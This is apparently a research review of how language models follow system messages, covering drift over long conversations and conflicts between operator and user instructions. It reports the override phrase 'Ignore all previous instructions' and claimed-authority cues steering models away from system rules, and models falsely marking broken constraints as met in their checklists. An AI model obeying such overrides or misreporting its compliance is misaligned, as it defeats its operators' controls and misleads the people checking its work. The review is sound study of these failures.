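The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in similarity on average across seven benchmarks. It explained 42.9% on GSM8K, where models can lay out their reasoning in many ways, but only 1.7% on MMLU, where most questions have a standard answer. The average probably overstates the effect of a minor edit because one of the three prompts set a different task. The remaining 75.6% includes differences between questions as well as run-to-run variation.

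Paraphrasing a prompt changed the outputs less than replacing it with an unrelated one in 118 of 128 combinations of models and benchmarks. But adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone could undo this on tasks with short answers. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, this addition cut the detector's score from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is chance.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, scored responses on success instead of similarity. They wanted to know why automatic searches for better system prompts work on some tasks and not others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote 16 system prompts and then produced 128 responses to each question under each prompt. A response scored 1 on IFBench if it met every constraint, and 1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, if its answer was correct.

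For one question, let *N* be the number of system prompts, *M* the number of responses per prompt, *pₙ* the true success rate with prompt *n*, and *p̄* the average of those rates. The expected variance among the measured success rates is

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] Σ *pₙ*(1 − *pₙ*)/*M* + (1/*N*) Σ (*pₙ* − *p̄*)².

The part containing *M* is the noise from sampling a limited number of responses, and it shrinks as *M* grows. The rest is the real difference between system prompts. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME.

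The IFBench result compares the variation between system prompts with the noise in an average of 128 responses, which is small. For a question with a success rate of about 50%, that noise has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the system prompt would count as the larger source of variation even if true success rates varied between prompts by only slightly more than that. The result therefore doesn't show that the system prompt matters more than chance for any single response.

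A prompt that helped with one IFBench request tended to help with others, but different prompts helped on different AIME questions. The benefits on AIME therefore increasingly cancelled out as Gao and colleagues averaged over more questions. For this small model, choosing a good system prompt improved constraint adherence more dependably than it improved performance on difficult mathematics. Every condition had a system prompt, so the experiment can't show how the model would do without one.

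### Repeated runs in each message

No published test seems to have checked whether putting text in the system message gives more consistent outputs over repeated runs than putting the same text in the user message. Experiments on placement compare average adherence or accuracy, and experiments on repeated runs do not vary where the text goes.

Wang and colleagues' length test would need only one more condition, with eight further samples per problem and the format rules at the start of the user message. Eight samples give a poor estimate of the spread for any single problem, but 500 problems together could reveal a modest average difference. To cover content as well, a tester could run each program and record how often all eight attempts at a problem pass.

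## Adherence as rules and conversation turns accumulate

A model is less likely to follow every rule in a system message as the number of rules grows, and it often follows earlier instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. Surrounding a single rule with other text in a file seems to reduce adherence much less. Some of the best evidence on long conversations concerns instructions in user messages, so it shows how adherence to standing instructions declines in general, but not whether putting them in a system message slows the decline.

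### More rules in one system message

In a 2025 stress test, Mu and colleagues adapted the system message of a real text-adventure game, a version of *The Secret of Monkey Island* set in Amsterdam. They added between one and 20 conditional rules, each requiring the model to output specific text when the player sent a certain message. They triggered every rule, in random order, during a single conversation. A model passed an attempt only if it responded correctly to every trigger, and it had 100 attempts at each number of rules.

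GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 all followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose. o3-mini did notably better than GPT-4o. The conversations contained nothing that contradicted the rules or was meant to trick the model. The real system messages that Mu and colleagues collected for their other experiments averaged 5.1 rules, so 20 rules is high but not absurd.

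A model can follow most of its rules and still have a pass rate near zero. If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 86% of the time will pass only 5% of conversations with 20 rules. Eliav likewise found almost no perfect responses by 80 rules. The number of turns also grew with the number of rules, because each rule needed its own trigger, so some of the decline may come from the longer conversations.

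Mu and colleagues also wrote 239 test cases for 14 system messages based on real ones, and made about half of the cases by adding a list of banned words. The list made the cases significantly harder for Llama 3.1 8B and for their own fine-tuned version of it. They suggest that too many rules overwhelm a model's "working memory", but the extra requirement would have lowered the pass rate even if the models had followed the original rules as often as before. Scoring the list separately would show whether it made the models worse at following the original rules.

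### Longer configuration files

Coding agents read standing instructions from configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the size and layout of these files affect adherence. The agent's software decides which chat role carries the file, so the results concern standing instructions, not the system role in particular.

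One rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". A program checked for the comment in 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. Without a configuration file, none of 1,669 functions had it. In the main set of tests, 67.7% had it when a 250-line file stated the rule near the top, so the file's content had a large effect. The next table covers that set, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on five tasks in a small web project.

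| Factor | Versions tested | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four factors had a statistically detectable effect on adherence. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for file size and for the contradicting rule, which was in a second file and banned comments inside functions. The data fit "no effect" better than the alternative McMillan specified, by a factor of about 10 for file size and 19 for the contradicting rule.

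The results for position and number of files are less certain. The observed drop from the first position to the last was 5.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±5.9 points, so the interval runs from about zero to almost 12. That range includes effects above six points, which McMillan argues the margin of error rules out. Using four files instead of one produced a similar drop, with similar uncertainty. These were the largest differences among several comparisons, so they are probably exaggerated, but the experiment can't exclude a moderate effect.

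The extra lines in the larger files were ordinary project guidance. The experiment shows that adding up to 500 of these lines did not make the agent less likely to follow one simple rule, but it doesn't show whether the agent followed the added lines. This result doesn't contradict the stress test, in which every added rule counted towards the score.

Adherence depended much more on the task than on the file. It was 84.4% when the agent built a button component, 71.3% when it built a new analytics dashboard, and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar, although the dashboard and sidebar required about the same number of functions. Adherence may have been lower for the sidebar because only that task consisted mainly of changing existing code, but one task is too little evidence to establish this.

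Adherence also fell as the agent wrote more functions in a session. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of including the comment by 5.6%. At that rate, a 68% chance would fall to about 54% after ten more functions. The pattern varied widely by task. Adherence showed no overall trend when the agent added a login system but fell steeply when it built the dashboard. In the dashboard's component files, adherence was 98% for the first three functions of a session, 66% for the 4th to 15th and 14% for the 16th to 23rd. It stayed high throughout in files that defined pages and layouts.

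McMillan noticed this trend while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs replication. The trend was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a larger codebase. Each session had a single user request, and the text that built up after the rule was the agent's own work, so drift apparently doesn't require a long exchange with a user.

### Longer conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues reported early evidence of instruction drift. They found that models followed a system message less well within a few rounds of dialogue. *SysBench*, from the same year, also tests multi-turn stability, but over only five rounds.

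Mu and colleagues inserted 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation, after the system message. They either put all the examples in one user message or spread them over alternating user and assistant turns. The examples generally distracted their fine-tuned Llama model more when spread over turns, and adding more examples increased the distraction only in that format. The assistant turns showed the model already doing the other task, so it had a precedent to follow as well as more text to process.

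Reasoning models were less affected by these distractions. Averaged over both formats, the reasoning model o3-mini passed 81.5% of the cases, compared with 54.6% for GPT-4o, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 passed 69.0%, compared with 48.0% for DeepSeek V3. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be especially good at retrieving relevant information from earlier in a conversation.

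In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested conversations of 50 turns. They took 1,446 constraints, such as avoiding pronouns, from real chats and simulated 200 users who each asked 50 everyday questions. The users stated all the constraints in their own messages. A language model judged each response, and a turn counted as successful only if the response met every active constraint.

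With one constraint, set in the first turn, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between turns 1 and 50. With three constraints from the start, it fell by 38%. When the user began with one and added two more later, it fell by 63%, but this figure overstates the drift because the last turn had three constraints to meet and the first had only one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost up to 12% with a single constraint and 25% with three from the start.

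The absolute scores may be slightly too low, because the judge recognized 98.8% of violations but only 88.3% of compliant answers in a check against answers of known quality. But a steady error rate would not create a decline over time.

A technical limit could have given system messages an advantage. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once, the oldest turns dropped out, possibly including the one that stated the constraint. An application that resends its system message with every request would avoid this. But Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed condition in which the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by 27%, so lost text can't explain all of the drift.

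Whenever the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. The recovery suggests that an instruction's age matters more than the conversation's total length, while the faster decline suggests that length also has some effect. Varshney and Yadav also saw adherence fall over much shorter scripted conversations, again with constraints from the user. Neither experiment tested the same constraints in a system message, so neither can show whether models would have followed them for longer there.

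### Attention to earlier instructions

A common explanation for drift is that the instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as text builds up after it. To produce each new token, a language model takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a system message of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would have a share of

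*P* / (*P* + *t*).

A 50-token system message would then have half the total weight after 50 more tokens, 5% after 950 and 1% after 4,950. The message stays in the context but contributes less to each new token.

Real models do not weight tokens equally, and later tokens can pass on information from the prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt's influence remains. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared their internal states at points along that text. Because the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts.

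Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−*α*, with *α* between about 0.55 and 0.7. If *α* is 0.6, making the text ten times as long cuts the difference to a quarter. The difference shrank at about the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word. Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually approach zero under certain conditions, but for trained models the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths tested. These models had no chat training, so models trained to follow system messages may behave differently.

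The text a model has already written can help it keep following an instruction. Xiang found that when models wrote their own continuations, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of later text in more than 80% of cases, but could not recover the prompt's details, wording or genre. A response that begins in French tends to stay in French because each new word follows other French words. A rule about a rare situation isn't reinforced in this way, so the model may be more likely to drift from it.

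Xiang also tested whether extra attention to the prompt would improve adherence. The method adds *s* log((*q* + 1)/*P*) to the prompt's attention scores, where *q* is the current position, *P* is the prompt's length in tokens, and *s* sets the strength. This multiplies the prompt's weight by ((*q* + 1)/*P*)^*s* before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For a 50-token prompt and *s* = 0.5, the multiplier is about 6 at position 2,000.

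When the system prompt said to answer only in French, this boost raised the share of 2,048-token outputs written entirely in French from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test made this problem worse by forcing the model to continue after its story had ended. A constant boost of the same average strength worked as well and caused less discussion of the instruction.

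The benefit was less clear in conversation. The larger model stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations without a boost and 91% with the stronger of two boosts. The difference is four conversations out of 32, which could easily be chance.

Split-softmax, which Li, Liu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for drift, also gives more weight to the system message. Mu and colleagues tried it in several configurations, including some that changed only part of the model's middle layers, and none improved performance much.

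The two results are compatible. In Xiang's test, small models had to apply a simple rule to every word for about 2,000 tokens. Many of Mu and colleagues' tests were short, so the system message had less attention to regain. Their tests also included complicated rules and conflicting requests, and a model can attend closely to a rule and still apply it badly.

Another method, which changes the model's predictions and leaves its attention alone, did improve adherence. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference:

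log *p*(guided) = log *p*(without) + *γ* [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)].

Here *p* is the probability of the next token, and *γ* = 1 gives ordinary generation. On System-IFEval, Mu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's perfect-response rate from 66.6% to 71.9% with *γ* = 1.1 and to 77.2% with *γ* = 1.9. The 77.2% is the best result from ten settings, so it may be slightly too high. The method raised their fine-tuned model's rate only from 84.0% to 85.1% at best. It also roughly doubles the computation because it makes two predictions for every token.

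### Rules that models can repeat but do not follow

If models drifted from rules only because they forgot them, they should also have trouble stating the rules they broke. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with DriftBench, in which models develop research proposals from 38 briefs. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints, such as a resource limit or a minimum sample size. In the main condition, the user asks for improvements over six turns, such as a more novel idea or an additional component.

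After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints there, so the answers never entered the main conversation. The brief stayed in the context throughout, and the longest conversation used only 6.3% of the available window. Every condition had the same system prompt, with instructions to stay faithful to the brief and keep track of its constraints. DriftBench therefore doesn't compare using a system message with using none, or one placement with another.

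The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many final proposals did not fully respect the constraints. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model restated the constraints correctly but broke or stretched at least one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals separately. The last two columns use Opus's judgements. Adherence is scored from 0 to 4, and the change is relative to a proposal written in a single turn.

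| Model | Restated but not followed, Opus judge (%) | Restated but not followed, GPT-5.4 judge (%) | Constraints not fully met (%) | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 | 2.9 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 | 2.6 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 | 7.0 | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 | 6.2 | −0.64 |
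| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 | 7.6 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 | 15.2 | −0.70 |

The rates in the first two columns are high partly because they count any proposal that doesn't fully meet every constraint. Models fully met at least 84% of individual constraints, and Opus rated about nine in ten of the counted proposals as stretching a constraint without clearly violating it. GPT-5.4's adherence was almost the same in a single turn, so its failures were not caused by drift over the conversation.

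Human raters were stricter than the Opus judge. Of the 486 constraints that both assessed, the raters found problems with 61 and the judge with 26. The raters found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The judges agree that repeated requests for improvement lower adherence, though they disagree about how often models fail.

Kruthof concludes that forgetting does not explain these failures. The restatements rule out the simplest form of forgetting but, as Kruthof acknowledges, they don't rule out a loss of attention. A direct question about the constraints may lead the model to retrieve them, even if they have little influence while it is writing a proposal.

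Other DriftBench results suggest that fading attention was not the main cause. Adherence was about 0.33 points lower under pressure than in a neutral condition where the user wrote only "Continue." for the same number of turns. Accounting for the length of the final proposal barely changed this gap. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of imperfect proposals under pressure rose from 42.1% on the first turn to 78.9% on the second, but only to 86.8% by the fifth. If attention had faded as text accumulated, adherence would probably have declined more gradually. The requests for novelty and extra components seem to have mattered more than the additional text.

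Reminders had mixed effects. When Kruthof had models return to the brief after the second and fourth turns, the failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Forgetting can't fully explain why a model still breaks its constraints after two reminders. SEQUOR's results are more compatible with an explanation based on attention, because accuracy declined over many turns and recovered when a new constraint was added.

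Kruthof also examined the compliance checklists that the models had to include with their final proposals. Among the five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases in which a proposal broke or stretched a constraint. The models listed the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a problem. Kruthof therefore recommends checking the proposal itself against the constraints, since a correct restatement of them is poor evidence that the model followed them.

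## When the user's instruction conflicts with the system message

When a user asks for the opposite of what the system message requires, many models follow the user. Models differ far more in how often they follow the system message in these conflicts than in how well they follow instructions that don't conflict. The result also depends on the kind of task and where the instructions are in the input, sometimes more than on whether an instruction is in the system message.

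### Winning a conflict and following a rule

The system role should matter most when instructions conflict. If the only rule about language is to answer in English, a model can follow it without knowing who wrote it. But if the system message requires English and the user requires French, the model has to choose, and it is supposed to use the roles to decide, because the wording of the two instructions doesn't show which has more authority.

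If a model rarely follows the system message when the user contradicts it, that is poor evidence that system messages fail in ordinary use. A model that always obeyed the latest instruction would override the system message in every conflict but follow it whenever the user didn't contradict it.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow instructions with and without conflicts. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, tool use, guarding a password, and language tasks such as extracting verbs. Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message, and the aligned version splits them among the message roles. The conflict version adds a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with the higher-ranked one. Programs scored how well each response carried out the higher-ranked instruction.

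The table below shows six of the 13 models. The first three score columns cover single-turn formatting tasks, in which the system message contains the rules and the user makes the request. The last column is the average conflict score across all nine tasks, including some conflicts between users and tool outputs.

| Model | Rules in user message (%) | Rules in system message (%) | System message contradicted by user (%) | All conflicts (%) |
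|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 | 47.8 |

Moving the rules to the system message lowered these formatting scores by about four points on average, close to the effect of placement that Mu and colleagues found. Contradicting the rules in the user message lowered the scores by another 52 points.

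Under this scoring, a model loses credit if it asks the user to clarify or tries to obey both instructions, even though some developers would accept either response. This strictness can't explain much of the drop in the formatting tasks, because in 87% of the errors there the model followed only the user's instruction.

A multi-turn version suggests that recency also matters. When the rules were in the system message and the earlier turn was compatible with them, the six models averaged 79.6%. The score fell to 59.5% when the user's earlier message contradicted the rules, and to 17.7% when the latest message did too. When the rules were instead in the user's latest message and only the earlier turn contradicted them, the models scored 84.2%, so they handled a user's change of mind well. But the rules' role and position changed together, so either could be responsible.

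### Conflicts over simple formats

Geng, Li and colleagues found similar failures with simpler requests in *Control Illusion* (2026). They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposing constraints, such as English or French, all capitals or all lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put each constraint in a pair in the system message in turn, which made 1,200 prompts. They also wrote longer versions with more context.

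The six models followed a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing opposed it. In conflicts, they followed the system message's constraint 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time, averaged over several layouts and both prompt lengths. GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o mini, although it was better at following single constraints.

The content of the instructions also affected which one the models followed. When both constraints were in one user message with no stated priority, every model tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and avoid particular words rather than include them. A test that always put "use lower case" in the system message would therefore overstate the effect of the system role. Geng and colleagues avoided this by also testing each pair with the two instructions swapped.

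These were mostly models from 2024, and newer ones can do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time on average. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because many of the newer benchmark's system messages forbid something, such as a word, a topic or the disclosure of data, and the user then tries to obtain it. A prohibition may be easier to uphold than an arbitrary choice between English and French. In these conflicts, models did worst on restrictions on which tools they could call. High scores on text may also not carry over to other inputs. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, models' *SysBench* results did not predict how well they handled conflicts about images.

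### Claimed authority

Besides the chat role, a message can signal authority by attributing an instruction to someone important, and models have read a lot of text in which people defer to managers, experts and majorities. Geng and colleagues tested whether these cues affect models more than the system role does. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed each to a different source, pairing a CEO with an intern, a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, or a majority of experts with a minority.

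They measured priority adherence, which ignores responses that satisfy neither constraint:

priority adherence = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

*R*₁ is the share of responses that follow only the higher-status constraint, and *R*₂ is the share that follow only the lower-status one.

| Model | System over user (%) | CEO over intern (%) | Journal over blog (%) | Majority over minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
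| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social cue produced a higher score than the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from their original training text, and that these hierarchies affect behaviour more than the roles introduced later.

The comparison is not fully direct. Each constraint had the higher status in half the prompts, so a model that ignored the cue completely would score 50%, whatever formats it preferred. All three models scored well above 50% with expert consensus, which is good evidence that this cue influenced them. The evidence for a CEO's authority is strong only for GPT-4o mini. Qwen-7B scored close to 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently sided with the intern more often than with the CEO.

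The system and user constraints were also in separate messages, with the user's last, while the social tests put both in one message. This may explain some of the difference between the scores. No prompt paired a system message with a conflicting demand from a CEO in the user message, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a customer could override a developer by claiming to be the CEO.

### Separating position, role and label

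A system message normally comes first, has its own role and reads like a policy. If a model follows a conflicting instruction instead, the system message's position, role or wording could be responsible. Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate these factors. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no response can satisfy together. The tasks involve choosing a tool, choosing where to write a file, formatting an output, ordering three steps, or deciding whether to carry out a restricted action.

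The competing instructions come from the operator (the company running the application), a configuration file, the user, a tool's output, and a note saved from an earlier session. In one scenario, each source specifies a different naming style for data fields. The operator specifies camelCase, the user kebab-case, and the tool's output capitals joined by underscores. Qwen3-8B followed the tool's output.

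Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models: five from Qwen 3, seven from Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They ran the Qwen models with thinking turned off and on, giving 26 model settings. Programs scored 1,887,356 replies without a language model as judge.

To separate the effect of role from that of position, the experiment kept the wording of the operator's text the same while varying its role and position. The text was a one-line instruction labelled "Operator policy for this deployment" or, in half the trials, the configuration file's instruction under its own label. It appeared either in the system message or as an ordinary user message, and either before or after the opposing instruction. The task always came last. For gpt-oss, "system message" here means the developer message, which carries the application's instructions in that model's format.

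The table gives the percentage of conflicts that the operator's instruction won in each layout, for four of the 26 settings.

| Model | Thinking | System message, first | Labelled user message, first | System message, last | Labelled user message, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 9.9 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | On | 42.3 | 47.1 | – | 60.1 |
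| gpt-oss-120b | On | 74.9 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 54.2 |

For Qwen3-8B, the instruction worked better as a user message than as a system message in both positions, and better last than first in both roles. For gpt-oss-120b, it worked better as a system message in both positions, and the advantage was much larger in the last position. Qwen 3.5 has no result for a late system message because its template rejects one. Every layout kept the label, so the experiment measures what the role adds to a label but not the effect of the label alone.

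In a larger set of conflicts, the operator's instruction always came first, in the system message. Qwen 3 followed it over the conflicting instruction 6.07% to 17.35% of the time, Qwen 3.5 11.66% to 41.50%, gpt-oss-20b 62.94% and gpt-oss-120b 75.73%. The Qwen models' low rates are partly due to the instruction's early position. When two instructions from the user, a tool or a saved note conflicted, Qwen 3 followed the earlier one only 11% to 31% of the time. But it followed the operator's instruction even less often in all ten settings, so the system role gave that instruction no visible protection. The gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction 21 to 27 percentage points more often than an earlier instruction from another source.

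These percentages include only replies that clearly followed one of the competing instructions. The gpt-oss models often did something else, such as asking for missing content. Counting all usable replies lowers the operator's win rate to 51.03% for gpt-oss-120b and 34.57% for gpt-oss-20b. The larger model still does better than Qwen3.5-122B, whose rate is about 30% when counted this way, but the smaller does no better than Qwen3.5-27B without thinking. Whether a request for clarification should count as a failure depends on the application.

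The effect of order also depends on whether the instructions are in the same message. When Laddha and colleagues put the user's instruction and the saved note in one message, models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. When the two were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Models also favored the first instruction within the system message, where they followed the second of two contradictory lines 11% to 36% of the time. A developer who adds a correction to the end of a long system message should therefore delete the rule it replaces.

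### Tool calls and file writing

The system role did worst in tasks that required a tool call or a file. When the operator's instruction came first, it won less often in the system message than as a labelled user message in all 26 settings, by 6.41 to 48.75 percentage points. The table shows the win rate for the system message minus that for the labelled user message, in percentage points, by type of task.

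| Model | Thinking | Tool calls and file writing | Ordering and refusal | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | −48.8 | −12.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | −6.4 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Off | −29.4 | −8.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | On | −12.1 | −0.1 | +12.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | On | −11.0 | +19.3 | +11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | On | −14.2 | +25.5 | +13.9 |

Laddha and colleagues noticed this pattern while exploring the data, so it needed a separate test. They had randomly split the scenarios in half and explored only one half. The loss in tool and file tasks appeared in all 26 settings in the other half too, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

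The cause of this result is less certain. All three model families' chat templates write the tool definitions into the system or developer turn, so an operator's instruction in the system message sits beside them, while the labelled user message comes after them. The instruction may have had less effect because it was next to a block of technical text, rather than because of its message role.

The format results fit this explanation, since those tasks had no tools of their own and no setting showed a clear loss. But the ordering and refusal tasks also had tool definitions in the same turn, and the system role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points on them, so the definitions can't be harmful in every task. They may interfere mainly when the instruction is about which tool to use or where to send its output. Testing this would require a template that puts the definitions somewhere else.

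Whatever the cause, a developer who uses the standard template will get the combined effect. This effect matters most for agents, which spend much of their time calling tools and writing files. The low scores that McCauley and colleagues reported for tool restrictions are consistent with this, though they didn't compare the system message with a labelled user message.

Most of the instructions in WhoWins are single lines written by Claude Opus 5 agents, while real system messages may include a rule among many others. Laddha and colleagues placed the instructions from 50 tool and file scenarios inside realistic text, including operator prompts of about 200 words. The operator's win rate fell from 75.7% to 45.8% for gpt-oss-20b and from 85.0% to 70.1% for gpt-oss-120b. It fell from 47.4% to 15.4% for Qwen3.5-122B without thinking but rose from 9.7% to 26.9% for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking. The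 short scenarios probably overstate how well gpt-oss would follow the operator's rule in a real application, and they are a poor guide to Qwen's exact rates.

The study also covers only open models from three families, two of which share a developer. Commercial models accessed through an API may differ in their training, hidden instructions and tool handling. Comparing Qwen with gpt-oss doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the models also use different chat formats.

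### Stating which instruction wins

Telling models to prioritize the system message did little to fix these failures in IHEval. Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system message that set out the full ranking of roles and told the model to follow it in a conflict. Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose only from 14.0% to 17.1%. GPT-4o's scores fell slightly on the password tasks and by six or seven points on the language and tool tasks.

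Wording the rule itself more forcefully helped some models. In IHEval's text-generation tasks, making the system message's instruction stricter raised the average score from 28.3% to 50.6%. Making the user's instruction stricter instead lowered it to 10.4%. When Geng and colleagues told models that they must always follow the system message's constraint, GPT-4o's compliance with short prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, but Llama 8B's rose only from 6.8% to 10.8%. McCauley and colleagues also found that strengthening the higher-priority instruction helped some models but not others.

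Forceful wording can work even if the model doesn't recognize the message's role. Users can write forcefully too, and in IHEval this reduced compliance with the system message. Shin's agents also responded to an appeal to a senior auditor's authority, although the message's role hadn't changed.

Newer models can apply a ranking when each instruction is labeled with its rank. In another WhoWins experiment, the system message said that lower priority numbers take precedence, and each of two conflicting instructions had a number from 1 to 6. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on obeyed the rule 98.5% of the time, and Qwen3.5-122B with thinking on did so 95.4% of the time. The smallest Qwen models without thinking were close to 50%. Counting every usable reply lowered Qwen3.5-27B's rate to 87.1%, so even the best model was not fully dependable.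 Numbered tags may be easier to apply than a ranking of roles because the model doesn't have to work out where each instruction came from. They would offer little security if users could add their own tags.

Developers can't count on models to report a conflict. In WhoWins, at most 2.92% of replies that chose between two instructions mentioned the disagreement or hedged. Geng and colleagues found rates from 0.1% for Qwen-7B to 20.3% for Llama 70B. Mentioning the conflict didn't ensure the right choice either. When Llama 70B mentioned it, the model followed only the user's constraint 37.7% of the time and only the system message's 30.7% of the time.

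### Models that respond to the system role

Balp-Straffon and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of how models follow instructions with and without a conflict. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON and plain English, and put each constraint in the system message in turn. The models nearly always met a constraint given alone, whichever message it was in. When the two messages conflicted, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the best model. Because the models could satisfy either constraint alone, nearly all of the failures in conflicts must come from the choice between instructions.

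To estimate how much the system role contributed, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both constraints in one user message. They define the system authority delta as

SAD = *C* − *D*.

With plain wording, *C* is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the instruction in the system message. *D* is the share in which it follows that same instruction when both instructions are in the user message. A positive *C* − *D* means that the model followed the instruction more often when it was in the system message.

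The delta was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for Gemma 4 E4B. It was close to zero for the smaller Gemma 4 E2B and for Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 result is a useful check because that model's template has no system role and merges the system text into the user's turn, so the two conditions are almost the same input. The delta was negative for Qwen2.5 7B (−0.15), Llama 3.3 70B (−0.26) and Llama 3.1 8B (−0.29).

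Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the last three models "anti-hierarchy", but their negative deltas could come from the separation of the instructions rather than from the system role itself. Moving a constraint to the system message also separates it from the opposing one. In WhoWins, splitting two instructions between messages reduced the first one's share of wins by 20 to 61 points without any change of role. A similar effect could also make a positive delta smaller. On gpt-oss-20b, which both studies tested, the first instruction's share of wins fell by 20 points in WhoWins, so the model's role effect may be larger than +0.20.

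Changing the wording of the conflict had the largest effect on the models whose results already differed most. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time. The same phrase did not cause a comparable drop in the three models with clearly positive deltas. Adding a claim of absolute priority over user input to the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

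### Signals inside the model

Before Llama 3.1 8B writes anything, its internal activations contain information about whether it will follow the system message or the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe using the activations at the last token of the input predicted which one the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance. A lack of this information is therefore unlikely to explain why the model follows the user.

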